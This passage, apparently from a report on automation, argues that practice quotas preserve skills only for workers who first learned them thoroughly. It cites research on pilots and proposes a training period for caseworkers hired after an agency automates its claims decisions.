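A quota also works only for people who already have the skill. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings on control skills apply only to pilots who first learned those skills thoroughly, and might not hold if airlines reduced that training. Caseworkers hired after an agency automates its decisions would have to decide claims full-time under an experienced colleague before moving to 75 claims a quarter, and the agency would have to set aside enough claims for them to learn on.
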